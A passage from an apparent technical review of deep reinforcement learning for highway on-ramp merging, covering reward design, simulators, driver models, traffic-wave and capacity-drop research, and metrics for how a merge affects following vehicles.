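# Deep reinforcement learning for highway on-ramp merging, and how far it takes account of surrounding traffic

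## The merging task and how a vehicle learns it

In on-ramp merging, a vehicle speeds up on an entrance ramp and moves into the through lanes of a highway, called the mainline. This is difficult to automate because the vehicle must fit between drivers who may not make room, and must do it before the ramp ends. Since about 2018, many researchers have used deep reinforcement learning (DRL) to train automated vehicles to merge. In DRL, a neural network chooses actions in simulated traffic, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts to increase that reward. The designer writes the formula for the reward, called the reward function, and so decides whether it covers only the vehicle's own safety, speed and comfort or also the merge's effect on drivers already on the highway.

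In *RACE-SM*, Poots (2024) argues that existing DRL methods are "focusing only on the goals of the ego vehicle", the automated vehicle that the learned policy controls. According to Poots, they neglect the surrounding vehicles, above all the leader and the follower, which drive directly ahead of and directly behind the ego vehicle in the lane it joins. Poots is milder when reviewing individual systems, finding that three consider only the ego vehicle's goals and two more consider surrounding vehicles, but not comprehensively. Reward functions with no term for other vehicles, and policies trained on them that force the follower to brake, would support the criticism. Earlier reward functions that penalize the follower's braking, or self-interested policies that do not disturb other vehicles, would weaken it.

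### Ramps, gaps and the end of the lane

Highway entrances have two basic shapes. In the US National Academies' *Design Guidance for Freeway Mainline Ramp Terminals* (2012), a taper-type entrance is a long, even wedge of pavement that narrows into the mainline, with 50 to 70 feet of length for every foot of width. Simulation studies usually reduce it to a single fixed merging point. A parallel-type entrance adds a full lane beside the mainline, long enough for a vehicle to reach nearly highway speed, and ends in a taper of about 300 feet (90 m). A vehicle merging from a taper ramp therefore controls little more than when and how fast it arrives, while one on a parallel ramp can move over anywhere along the added lane and must also choose where.

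Poots complains that DRL studies rarely consider the parallel shape, although it is more common. Older figures show that it was more common in the United States, at least. In a survey reported in *Chapter 8. Interchanges* of a Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) design handbook, 34 of the 45 states that answered used parallel entrances. *Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, McPhee and Azad, 2019) uses a taper ramp. Taper entrances lead to more forced merges, which Reilly and colleagues defined in 1989, long before anyone trained a merging policy, as merges that make a vehicle behind brake or switch quickly to the next lane. The handbook draws on their study.

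A vehicle still on the ramp has no literal leader or follower, so researchers project it onto the mainline. Lin and colleagues place it at the same distance from the merging point as it is on the ramp, and treat the cars directly ahead of and behind that position as its leader and follower. If the merging vehicle slows down, the follower passes it and becomes the leader, so the vehicle chooses a gap largely by choosing its speed.

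The survey *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the end of the merging lane as an obstruction that a vehicle must merge in time to avoid. It notes that driving slowly and waiting for a wide gap is safer but takes longer and lowers the ramp's capacity. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a vehicle covers a 200 m merging lane in eight seconds. The National Academies cite observations by Hunter and Machemehl that human drivers on poorly designed ramps merge more aggressively and leave part of the lane unused because they fear getting trapped at the end.

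Some designers write the deadline into the reward. In *CARGO* (2026), a method that trains several connected vehicles together, each vehicle still on the ramp receives the penalty

$$r = -\exp\left[-\frac{(C-L)^2}{\sigma^2}\right]$$

where *C* is the distance it has travelled along the ramp, *L* is the length of the ramp and σ sets how early the pressure begins. The penalty is close to zero far from the end, −0.37 at a distance σ short of it, and −1 at the end itself. Taken alone, such a term favours a tight gap now over a wide one later, so whatever protects the follower has to come from elsewhere in the formula.

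### Why researchers turned to learning

Engineers first programmed vehicles to merge by rules. A gap-acceptance rule, for example, lets the vehicle move over once the gap in the target lane is large enough. Boss, the car that won the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government contest for driverless cars, merged by a slot-based scheme of this general kind. Poots grants that rules work in common situations but notes that nobody can write one for every case. Optimisation-based methods replace the rules with a calculation. In model predictive control (MPC), the vehicle predicts how the traffic around it will move over the next few seconds, computes the sequence of accelerations that scores best, carries out the first of them, and starts again. This needs a good model of human drivers, and, as Lin and colleagues note, the computation can become too slow for real time when many vehicles take part.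 Designers can guard against bad predictions by planning for the worst case, but Tian and colleagues object that the vehicle then drives too cautiously. Learning promised to avoid these problems. The heavy computation happens in training, a small network then needs very little computing time on the road, and nobody has to give the vehicle an explicit model of other drivers (though the simulator contains one). Optimisation remains competitive, however. In *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026), two MPC-based controllers, one of them coupled to a policy learned at intersections, completed 83.3 to 87.8% of the hardest merges in a setting new to both. In those merges, the speed adjustments learned at intersections could interfere with the solver.

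### Reinforcement learning, from the ramp

Reinforcement learning divides the drive into short time steps. At each step, the state is a list of numbers giving the ego vehicle's speed, its distance to the end of the lane, and the gaps to the leader and follower and their speeds. The action is what the vehicle does next, such as accelerating at 1 m/s² or changing lane. The simulator then advances one step and returns a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, and in DRL it is a neural network.

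Researchers model this as a Markov decision process, which assumes that the state contains everything needed to make the best decision. Poots acknowledges that merging breaks this assumption because the ego vehicle cannot observe what the other drivers intend.

Training aims at the sum of all future rewards rather than at the next one, and it gives later rewards less weight:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

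Here $r_t$ is the reward at step *t* and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. Poots and Lin et al. both set γ to 0.99 and use ten steps per second. In a simplified example, a completed merge earns +1, a collision earns −1 and nothing else counts. Cutting in ahead of an approaching car completes the merge in five seconds, or fifty steps, so its reward is worth 0.99⁵⁰, about 0.61, at the start. Letting the car pass and merging behind it takes eight seconds, so the reward is worth about 0.45. The discount alone favors the faster merge, which is why Lin et al. saw no need for a separate time penalty.

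The Q-value attaches such a sum to a particular choice. It is the discounted reward that the vehicle can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows policy π from then on:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over possible outcomes, since traffic does not unfold the same way twice. If cutting in ahead ends in a collision with probability *p*, again after five seconds, its Q-value in the toy case is 0.61 × (1 − 2*p*), which stays above 0.45 until *p* reaches about 13%. A policy that maximised this reward would accept a one-in-ten risk of a crash to save three seconds. A larger collision penalty would fix that, but it would not directly discourage merges that make the follower brake hard, because the follower's braking is not included in the sum. Such a merge scores the same as one that leaves the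 follower undisturbed, provided neither ends in a crash.

To learn Q-values, algorithms exploit the fact that consecutive ones must fit together. Under the best policy, the Q-value of an action equals the reward it brings at once plus γ times the Q-value of the best action in the next state:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s_{t+1},a')\,\right]$$

Training repeatedly adjusts the network to shrink the difference between the two sides.

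Four algorithms recur in the merging literature. The deep Q-network (DQN) learns a Q-value for each action on a fixed list and picks the action with the highest value. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) handles continuous actions with two networks. The critic learns Q-values, and the actor outputs an exact acceleration and is trained to choose accelerations that the critic scores higher. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also has an actor and a critic, but its actor samples actions from a learned distribution, and training rewards it for keeping that distribution wide so that it continues to explore. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns action probabilities directly. It raises the probability of actions that did better than its critic predicted, and limits each update so that one batch of experience cannot change the policy too much.

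In Stable Baselines3, a widely used software library, DQN takes only discrete actions, DDPG and SAC take only continuous ones, and PPO takes either (*RL Algorithms*). But one of the merging systems that Poots reviews uses a discrete variant of SAC. Poots trained with both DQN and PPO and kept PPO because DQN never settled at zero collisions.

### A training loop in a simulator

Untrained policies crash often, so researchers train them in simulation. The most common simulator is SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), which moves each vehicle individually using formulas for following, lane changing and behaviour at intersections. Poots's training loop in SUMO works as follows.

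1. SUMO fills a two-lane highway with traffic and places the ego vehicle on the ramp at 13 m/s, half the usual speed on the mainline.
2. Through TraCI, SUMO's interface for outside programs, the training software reads the state as 14 numbers: six speeds, four gaps, the ego vehicle's position along and across the road, its lane and the number of lanes.
3. The policy network picks one of 14 actions, which are 13 accelerations between −3 and +3 m/s² and a lane change.
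4. SUMO advances all vehicles by 0.1 s. The ego vehicle carries out its action and the others obey their formulas.
5. The software computes the reward and stores it with the state and the action.
6. After a batch of such steps, PPO updates the network, and the loop goes on with the new policy. A collision, or 150 simulated seconds, resets the traffic with a fresh random pattern.

Twenty copies of this loop ran in parallel for a total of 15 million steps, or about seventeen days of simulated driving. Lin and colleagues also used 0.1 s steps and trained each of their policies for 1.5 million steps, which took around ten hours of computing.

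The short step also makes the other drivers react faster. SUMO's default step is one second, according to its *Basic Definition*, and *Car-Following-Models* explains that simulated drivers react at every step unless the user sets a longer interval. At 0.1 s, the follower responds to a merge several times faster than a person could.

The other common simulator is highway-env, a lighter package for research on driving decisions. *A Review on Reinforcement Learning-based Highway Autonomous Vehicle Control* lists SUMO for eight of the studies it covers and highway-env for three, all on merging. In highway-env's stock merging task, Farama Foundation's *Merge*, the ego vehicle drives on the mainline instead of the ramp. It earns reward for keeping up its speed, avoiding collisions and making room for vehicles that come off the ramp. The default weights are −1 for a collision, 0.2 for high speed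 and −0.5 on a term for the speed of the merging vehicles. A standard test environment has therefore long included a term for other vehicles' progress, but it applies to a mainline car letting others in. A researcher who wants to train the merging car has to move the ego vehicle to the ramp and rewrite the reward. The simulation runs at 15 steps a second and the policy decides once a second, far less often than in Poots's loop.

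### How simulated drivers react

The other cars in these studies follow a formula, and it largely determines how much a merge appears to hurt them. SUMO's default is a model named Krauss, but Poots and Lin and colleagues both chose the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which is also the default in highway-env. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, give it in its usual form, which multiplies out to

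$$\dot v = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The left-hand side is the driver's acceleration. The driver's speed *v*, the bumper-to-bumper gap *s* to the vehicle ahead, and the speed difference Δ*v* change from moment to moment. Δ*v* is the driver's speed minus that of the vehicle ahead, so it is positive when the gap is closing. The remaining symbols describe the driver.

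| Symbol | Meaning | Value for a car in Kesting and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 120 km/h |
| $T$ | time gap the driver wants to the vehicle ahead | 1.5 s |
| $s_0$ | gap the driver keeps at a standstill | 2 m |
| $a$ | maximum acceleration | 1.4 m/s² |
| $b$ | comfortable braking | 2 m/s² |
| $\delta$ | how acceleration fades as speed nears $v_0$ | 4 |

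The first two terms make the driver speed up towards $v_0$. The last term makes the driver brake, and it grows with the square of the ratio of the desired gap $s^*$ to the actual gap $s$. At each step the simulator computes the acceleration and moves the car accordingly.

In this formula, a merge is a sudden drop in *s*. If a vehicle enters 30 m ahead of a follower and both are travelling at 80 km/h, the values in the table give an $s^*$ of about 35 m and braking of 0.8 m/s², which a person would manage by easing off the accelerator. If the vehicle enters at the same distance but 5 m/s slower, the term with Δ*v* nearly doubles $s^*$ and the braking rises to about 6 m/s². The follower therefore has to brake much harder for a ramp vehicle that has not got up to speed than the gap alone would suggest.

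The formula brakes too hard at small gaps. If the vehicle enters 10 m ahead at equal speed, the formula gives a deceleration of about 16 m/s², more than a car can achieve. Kesting and colleagues simulated this case with braking capped at 8 m/s². The IDM driver reached the cap, although the researchers judged the situation only mildly critical because the gap was not closing. Their modified model also avoided a crash, braking at no more than 2 m/s². Counts of hard braking in IDM traffic may therefore overstate how much a close merge at matched speed would disrupt a human follower.

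For collisions, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. Treiber and colleagues designed the IDM to be collision-free, and an IDM driver simulated in 0.1 s steps is never distracted, so a low collision rate in such traffic is weaker evidence about traffic with human drivers.

A driver simulated with the IDM also reacts only to the vehicle ahead in its own lane, so it makes no room for a car still on the ramp unless the simulator adds a rule for it. Lin and colleagues let mainline cars slow down once the merging vehicle enters the small junction area where ramp and highway meet. Poots varied cooperation between drivers, making half of the simulated drivers in the right-hand lane uncooperative in training and a quarter of them in the tests.

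## What a merge does to the traffic behind it, and how to measure that

A merge first affects the follower, the driver directly behind the merging car. This driver now has a shorter gap ahead, often behind a slower car, and eases off or brakes until the gap feels right again. The next driver sees the follower slow down and does the same, slightly later and slightly further back, and so does the driver after that. The slowing travels backwards along the lane while the cars keep moving forward. In light traffic it may fade after a car or two, because drivers have enough room to let a gap shrink without braking, but in dense traffic they don't.

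### How the slowing travels upstream

The simplest model of this process comes from Newell, who proposed in 2002 that a driver in a line of cars copies the path of the car ahead, a fixed time τ later and a fixed distance *d* further back:

$$x_n(t+\tau) = x_{n-1}(t) - d$$

Here $x_n(t)$ is the position of the *n*-th car at time *t*. If one car brakes, the car behind it brakes τ seconds later and *d* metres upstream, so the slowing moves backwards at a speed of *d*/τ. Tang and Hu (2025), in *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates*, used this model to build a theory of merging and checked it against recorded vehicle paths from Interstate 80 in California. The waves there moved upstream at 16 to 22 km/h, 19 km/h on average, and a standing queue held 113 cars per kilometre of lane. These figures imply a *d* of about 8.8 m and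 a τ of about 1.7 s, so after a minute the slowing has reached roughly the 36th car, about 320 m back. Stop-and-go waves on German freeways move at a similar speed, about 15 km/h according to Treiber and colleagues.

Drivers in Newell's model copy a disturbance exactly, so it neither grows nor fades within a dense line of cars, whereas real disturbances do both. Yoo and Langari (2020), in *A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging*, mention the "slinky effect", in which a disturbance grows and a small delay at one point leads to severe congestion further back.

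In Tang and Hu's account, the ego vehicle enters the mainline more slowly than the traffic and keeps accelerating. The cars ahead pull away, leaving a stretch of empty road in front of it. The cars behind bunch up, and the back of this queue moves upstream as a wave. Once the ego vehicle reaches the speed of the traffic, the queue begins to clear from the front, which sends a second, faster wave upstream. Drivers beyond the point where the second wave catches the first never notice the merge, but in very heavy traffic the two waves may not meet.

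### How much flow the road loses

The empty stretch in front of the merging vehicle is lost capacity, because no car passes the ramp while it goes by. Tang and Hu worked out how much. If μ is the largest flow the lane can carry, the flow that remains with merging traffic is

$$\mu' = \mu\left[1 - q_r\,\frac{(v_u - v_M)^2}{2\,\alpha\, v_u}\right]$$

where $q_r$ is the number of vehicles merging per second, $v_u$ the speed of the mainline, $v_M$ the speed at which a vehicle merges and α its acceleration afterwards. The fraction is a time. A vehicle that merges at $v_M$ needs $(v_u - v_M)/\alpha$ seconds to reach the speed of the traffic, and a car already travelling at $v_u$ would have covered the same distance sooner. The difference between the two times is how long the lane stands empty. Multiplied by the number of merges per second, it gives the share of each second in which nobody passes.

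The time a merge leaves the lane empty grows with the square of the speed difference, so a slow merge wastes far more of it than a slightly slow one. If the mainline moves at 26 m/s and the merging vehicle accelerates at 1.5 m/s², a merge at 13 m/s (the speed at which Poots places vehicles on the ramp) leaves the lane empty for 2.2 s, and a merge at 24 m/s for 0.05 s. With 400 vehicles an hour coming off the ramp, the slow merges would take away about a quarter of the lane's capacity and the fast ones about half a percent.

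On Interstate 80 the formula came close. Each hour, 768 vehicles merged at about 24 km/h into traffic cruising at 48 km/h. Tang and Hu put the lane's maximum flow at 1,538 vehicles an hour and predicted 1,174 with the merging traffic. The recorded flow was 1,120. In a second period they predicted 1,230, and the recorded flow was 1,294. Both errors are below 5%, although no parameter in the formula was fitted to the flow it predicts. But the 1,538 was calculated from the wave speed, the queue density and a cruising speed that was already low. The comparison supports the formula for slow, crowded traffic, but it does not measure how much flow a freely moving highway loses when it breaks down.

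Merging late, at high speed, therefore disturbs the mainline less, but it leaves fewer gaps to choose from. Tang and Hu require a gap long enough for both the follower and the merging vehicle to brake to a stop, so the faster the ego vehicle drives, the longer the gap it needs. In their test case, with 1,600 vehicles an hour, 15% of them from the ramp, and a mainline at 105 km/h, the chance that a given gap is long enough falls from about 3.4% at 56 km/h to 1.4% at full speed. They compared three strategies over 1,000 random traffic patterns. Taking the first acceptable gap caused 141 vehicle-seconds of delay, waiting until the end of the lane caused 131, and calculating the best merging point caused 120. Minimising crash risk instead of delay gave nearly the same result (122 vehicle-seconds), which suggests that safe merges and merges that preserve flow are largely the same. That agreement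 is partly built in, however, since both scores grow with the speed difference between the ego vehicle and the traffic.

### The capacity drop on real roads

Capacity drop is the fall in flow past a bottleneck once a queue has formed behind it. The clearest field measurement at a ramp comes from Cassidy and Rudjanakanoknad (2005), in *On-Ramp Metering Experiments to Increase Freeway Merge Capacity*. They filmed a merge on northbound Freeway 805 in San Diego from bridges over the road and counted vehicles by hand. On 21 October 2003, the flow across all lanes fell at 6:16 a.m. from 9,600 vehicles an hour to 8,700, a loss of almost 10%. On 11 August 2004, it fell from 9,650 to 8,600, or 11%.

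The video also showed that a queue built up in the shoulder lane, which ramp vehicles join, before the drop. Each time the queue reached about 16 vehicles on a 240 m stretch, drivers began to change lanes to get around the slow cars. These lane changes spread the queue across the freeway, and the total flow dropped. The researchers described the count of 16 as reproducible with "uncanny" regularity.

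In this study, unlike most others, the researchers intervened in the traffic. Five minutes after the first drop, they cut the inflow from the ramp from 740 to 400 vehicles an hour using the ramp meter, a traffic signal that lets cars onto the highway at a set rate. Lane changing subsided at once and the queue cleared by 6:33. When they restored the old rate at 6:37, the merge again carried 9,600 vehicles an hour for four minutes, then dropped to 8,750. *Increasing Capacity of an Isolated Merge by Metering its On-Ramp* reports that no recovery in the first round of these tests lasted longer than 13 minutes. Even so, changing only the ramp inflow raised the flow of the whole freeway, which is good evidence that merging traffic causes at least part of the drop. The evidence comes from only one site, though, and shows the combined effect of many merges without tracing the drop to a single car.

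Elsewhere the size of the drop varies widely. *A Second Order Model of Capacity Drop at Expressway Lane-Drop Bottlenecks* (2025) reports that one lane near a merge on the Hanshin Expressway in Osaka carried 1,396 vehicles an hour at the moment of breakdown and 1,283 afterwards, about 8% less. *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways* (Anupriya, Graham and colleagues, 2021) lists sixteen sets of measurements, most of them at on-ramps, with drops ranging from practically nothing at a San Diego ramp in 1990 to 25% on the M6 in Britain.

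The zero on that list comes from the economists Anderson and Davis, who compared the flow before and after a queue formed at three Californian bottlenecks over several hundred days and found no drop. They objected that engineers had each relied on a handful of days. Anupriya and colleagues agree that more days are needed but criticise Anderson and Davis for dating the start of the queue to the moment when speed at the nearest upstream detector fell below 30 mph (48 km/h). A threshold like that can misplace the start and blur the comparison. The dispute matters less for ramps, because the sites were places where the road loses a lane and had no ramp meter to switch the effect on and off, as there was in San Diego.

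Traffic flow can drop because drivers hesitate, as well as because vehicles merge slowly. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects*, used drones to film two stretches of road in Nanjing where traffic both joins and leaves, and found that hesitation caused much of the loss. After slowing down, some drivers take several seconds longer than usual to speed up again, and a gap opens in front of them that nobody fills. In one line of cars, two drivers hesitated for about 3.5 and 4.2 s. This hesitation is temporary and can happen to any driver, whereas timid drivers always keep a long distance. Sharp braking and aggressive lane changes often trigger it, so a merge that makes the follower brake hard can reduce the road's flow even after the ego vehicle has got up to speed.

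Two further findings in that paper show that ten merges in dense traffic do not do ten times the harm of one. When a vehicle joins at the speed of the lane, flow past the ramp may rise for a short time, because drivers accept a short gap at first and widen it only gradually. A gap left by a hesitating driver can also shrink again when a wave from a disturbance further ahead slows the cars ahead of the gap.

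### How people merge

Human drivers also disturb traffic when they merge, and they give a standard of comparison. In *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied about 95 minutes of overhead video of a crowded Chinese on-ramp. They extracted 1,077 merges and timed each from when the car's left front wheel crossed the line to when its centre did. They labelled 288 merges "rude" and 789 "courteous", according to how the mainline drivers behaved. A merge counted as rude if a mainline car that was behind the merging vehicle at the start had passed it by the end.

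In the rude merges the merging vehicle travelled 27.5 m between the two moments, against 18.4 m in the courteous ones. Its speed fell until the middle of the manoeuvre, when the two cars were almost side by side, and then rose by about 60%. Wang and colleagues tentatively conclude that courtesy may improve traffic efficiency. Part of the difference follows from the definition, because a driver who must wait for another car to pass will cover more ground while straddling the line. Rude merges also happened more often near the end of the ramp, where drivers push in whether or not they have room, and the researchers did not separate the effect of location from the effect of the neighbouring driver's behaviour. They also did not measure anything further back in the queue.

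The follower slowed down in both groups. In the rude merges it kept slowing throughout to let the merging vehicle in, after the car ahead of it had refused to. By the end, the merging vehicle had only about 5 to 7 m in front and behind. Some braking by the follower is thus normal when merging in a jam, and a policy that never caused any would be more considerate than the human drivers at this ramp.

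Yoo and Langari asked which style of merging disturbs the mainline least, but they asked it of simulated drivers. Their model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and chooses the move that looks best given how the other will respond. The merging driver decides whether to move over or stay in the merge lane, and the mainline driver decides whether to yield. Each driver has an aggressiveness between 0 and 1, which changes how much headway the driver wants and how far ahead the driver looks. The researchers then recorded two effects on the mainline car. The longitudinal disturbance adds up the speed it loses over time,

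$$D_{\text{long}} = \int \max(v_0 - v,\ 0)\, dt$$

with $v_0$ its speed before the merge and *v* its speed at each moment. The result is a distance, the number of metres by which the car falls behind where it would have been. The lateral disturbance is how far it moves sideways by changing lanes.

A very cautious mainline driver lost the least distance and changed lanes least often when the merging driver was of normal aggressiveness. Both disturbances were much larger when the merging driver was very aggressive or very timid. A very aggressive driver cut in close and forced the mainline driver to brake or swerve, while a very timid one was slow to merge, so the mainline driver slowed down to wait. A mainline driver of normal temperament lost a moderate distance whatever the merging driver did, but again changed lanes more often when the merging driver was very aggressive or very timid. Aggressive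 mainline drivers mostly went past the merging car and lost little speed, though they sometimes changed lanes.

The result fits Tang and Hu's formula, in which slow merges do more harm to the traffic behind, and suggests that a cautious merge is not necessarily a considerate one. Yoo and Langari call the result semi-quantitative. It comes from a simulation of a handful of cars in traffic that was not dense, and the behavior of timid drivers is an assumption of the model, not based on recordings of real ones.

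### Two example merges

Two invented merges help compare ways of measuring the effect. All mainline cars travel at 26 m/s, the mean desired speed in Poots's simulation, and every car is 5 m long. Gaps are measured from bumper to bumper.

In merge A the ego vehicle moves over at once, at 24 m/s. It enters an 80 m gap with its midpoint 5 m behind the centre, leaving 32.5 m between its rear bumper and the follower. In merge B it moves over three seconds later, at 26 m/s, and enters the centre of a 100 m gap, leaving 47.5 m. The two merges take place in different traffic and are meant for comparing outcomes. A driver could not choose between them on the spot, because a vehicle speeding up from 24 to 26 m/s over three seconds falls back only 3 m relative to the mainline, too little to reach another gap.

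The follower's braking comes from the IDM, here with *a* = 2.6 m/s², *b* = 4.5 m/s², *T* = 1 s, $s_0$ = 2 m and a desired speed of 26 m/s. Since the follower already drives at its desired speed, the two terms for free driving cancel, and its deceleration is $a(s^*/s)^2$, where *s* is the gap it has and $s^*$ the gap it wants. In A,

$$s^* = 2 + 26 \times 1 + \frac{26 \times 2}{2\sqrt{2.6 \times 4.5}} \approx 35.6\ \text{m}, \qquad 2.6 \times \left(\frac{35.6}{32.5}\right)^2 \approx 3.1\ \text{m/s}^2$$

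In B the speeds match, so the last term of $s^*$ is zero, the desired gap is 28 m, and the deceleration is 2.6 × (28/47.5)² ≈ 0.9 m/s².

| | Merge A | Merge B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle | 24 m/s | 26 m/s |
| Gap it joins | 80 m | 100 m |
| Gap left to the follower | 32.5 m | 47.5 m |
| Speed at which that gap closes | 2 m/s | 0 |
| Time to collision | about 16 s | none |
| Follower's braking | 3.1 m/s² | 0.9 m/s² |
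| Its braking had nobody merged | 0.3 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² |

The last row is there because the IDM formula makes a driver at its desired speed brake slightly behind another car, however distant. The merge causes the rest of the braking, 2.8 m/s² in A and 0.7 m/s² in B. Of the 3.1 m/s² in A, the short gap alone would cause 1.9, and the 2 m/s shortfall in speed adds the other 1.2.

### Four ways to measure the effect

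"Taking account of surrounding traffic" can mean considering the follower's safety, its comfort, or the flow of the whole road. Each needs a different measure, and a policy can score well on one and badly on another.

**Time to collision (TTC)** is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it closes. Poots counts it among the social metrics, unlike older ones such as the collision rate. It measures danger if neither driver reacts. In A it is 32.5/2, about 16 s, so an alarm set at 10 s would not go off, although the follower brakes at 3 m/s². With that gap, the ego vehicle would have to be more than 3.25 m/s slower than the follower to trigger the alarm. TTC also misses close merges at matched speed. If a car merges 5 m ahead of the follower and both are travelling at 26 m/s, there is no TTC because the gap is not closing. At the Chinese ramp, Wang and colleagues found that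 the TTC between the merging vehicle and the follower changed less during the merge than the TTC to the leader, even though the follower was slowing down to make room.

**Braking imposed on the follower** is the follower's deceleration after the merge minus what it would have been anyway. It captures discomfort that TTC misses, and it clearly separates A from B. But the result depends on the assumed driver. With Kesting and colleagues' parameters for a car, the same calculation gives about 3.4 m/s² in A and 0.2 m/s² in B, while a driver who follows Newell's rule with a one-second delay and a standstill spacing of 7 m would not brake in either. In A, this driver needs 33 m from front bumper to front bumper and has 37.5 m, which shrinks by about 2 m while the ego vehicle accelerates at 1 m/s².

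Tang and Hu score crash risk with another related measure, the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC), which they compute as the squared speed difference divided by the gap. In A, this gives 0.12 m/s², about a twenty-fifth of the IDM value. DRAC is how hard the follower must brake to avoid a collision, while the IDM value is how hard it will brake to get its usual distance back, which is the relevant quantity for the driver's comfort. Neither number includes the cars further back, and a single peak value does not distinguish a one-second tap on the brake from ten seconds of braking. Yoo and Langari's lost distance would distinguish them, since it also depends on how long the follower is slowed. A follower that drops from 26 to 24 m/s for five seconds loses 10 m, or about 0.4 s of travel.

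**Displaced lane changes** are lane changes that mainline drivers make to get out of the way of the merge. They are worth counting because in San Diego, drivers avoiding the slow shoulder lane spread the queue across the freeway. A follower who moves left instead of braking shows no deceleration and may have an excellent TTC, while a driver in the next lane has to slow down. But the count includes drivers who would have changed lanes anyway, treats a relaxed move into an empty lane like a forced one, and ignores drivers who stayed in their lane and braked. In a simulation with one mainline lane, the count is always zero because there is no other lane to move into.

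**Delay to all traffic** is the difference in total travel time between two simulations of the same traffic, one with the merging vehicle and one without. It is the broadest of the four measures, since it includes the whole chain of drivers upstream, but also the hardest to interpret. Any extra car uses some capacity, however well it merges, so part of the delay comes from the ramp vehicle's presence and only the rest from how it drove. Comparing two merging policies in the same traffic removes the first part. On a real road, the same traffic can't be repeated, and the closest substitute is an experiment like the one with the San Diego ramp meter.

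Delay is also a poor measure of danger. On a nearly empty road, a reckless cut-in causes almost no delay because there is nobody behind to hold up. When traffic is close to breaking down, a careful merge can appear to cause a long delay. If demand in San Diego stayed at 9,600 vehicles an hour after the flow had dropped to 8,700, the queue would grow by 900 vehicles in an hour, and the total delay would be 450 vehicle-hours. A comparison of two runs could attribute most of that delay to whichever car happened to be sixteenth in the shoulder lane, even if it had merged as carefully as the fifteen before it.

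## Reward functions that count only the merging vehicle

Some merging rewards add up only a few terms about the ego vehicle's own trip, such as whether it crashes, how soon it merges and how smooth the ride is. They don't measure the follower's braking or the delay to the traffic behind it. Poots faults three systems from 2020 to 2023 for considering only the ego vehicle's goals. Older and newer systems have similar rewards, though several of them cover the follower in some way, usually in a term labelled safety.

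### What the usual terms cover

Six terms recur in these formulas. Headway, the last in the table, means the gap to a neighbouring car.

| Term | Usual form | Effect on the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | large penalty if the ego vehicle hits another car | protects it from a crash, but hard braking that prevents a crash costs nothing |
| Success | bonus for reaching a point beyond the merge | none |
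| Speed | bonus for driving fast, or close to the speed of traffic | helps if it brings the ego vehicle up to mainline speed before it merges |
| Time | small penalty per step, or the discount factor alone | favours the nearest gap, even a tight one |
| Jerk | penalty on the ego vehicle's own jerk | none directly, though the follower may end up making the adjustments instead |
| Headway | penalty for short gaps | protects it if the term includes the gap behind the ego vehicle |

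The weights on the reward terms matter as much as the choice of terms. Suppose the reward is −0.05 per step for jerk, −1 for a crash and +1 for a completed merge. Without discounting, a merge that takes 100 steps totals −4 (−5 for jerk and +1 for success), while a crash after 20 steps totals only −2 (−1 for jerk and −1 for the crash). A policy trained on this reward may learn to crash early. Bagwe, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust On-Ramp Merging via Augmented Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, warn of this and recommend small penalties for jerk and time. Their own reward also has a congestion term, which grows with the average speed of the cars in each of the two mainline lanes. They trained on it with ordinary PPO, which does not require a designer to leave other drivers out of the reward.

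### Six systems, 2017 to 2023

Wang and Chan (2017) proposed the oldest of these systems in *Formulation of Deep Reinforcement Learning Architecture Toward Autonomous Driving for On-Ramp Merge*, but had not yet tested it. It is a DQN whose input comes from a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries information from one time step to the next. The LSTM takes in nine numbers per step. Five describe the merging vehicle (speed, position, heading and the distances to the lane markings on either side), and four give the speeds and positions of the cars at the front and back of the gap. Wang and Chan planned to train the LSTM on real merges filmed from a high pole, so that it would summarise how the other drivers had behaved. The actions are a continuous acceleration and steering angle. The reward is a weighted sum that penalises harsh acceleration and steering, short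 distances to the surrounding vehicles, and slow driving on a free road.

A year later they had a trained policy. In Wang and Chan (2018), in *Autonomous Ramp Merge Maneuver Based on Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Action Space*, the LSTM and the steering are gone. The state consists of the speeds and positions of the ego vehicle, the leader and the follower, along with the speed limit, and the action is any acceleration up to 2.5 m/s² or braking up to 4.5 m/s². A DQN normally needs a fixed list of actions. Wang and Chan got around this by giving the Q-value a fixed shape,

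$$Q(s,a) = A(s)\,\bigl(B(s)-a\bigr)^2 + C(s)$$

where neural networks compute *A*, *B* and *C* from the state and *A* is always negative. The curve then has a single peak at *a* = *B*(*s*), and the network outputs the best acceleration directly.

The 2018 reward has terms for acceleration, speed, distance to the leader and distance to the follower. Training ran for 1.6 million steps, or about 8,000 merges, among simulated cars that could yield to the ego vehicle or pass it. Wang and Chan published only training curves, without a crash rate. The rewards for acceleration and for distance to the leader settled, but the reward for distance to the follower kept fluctuating. Wang and Chan said this happened because the follower controls part of that distance and because they had put more weight on safety in front, so the policy kept clear of the leader "while compromising the distance to the gap-back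 vehicle".

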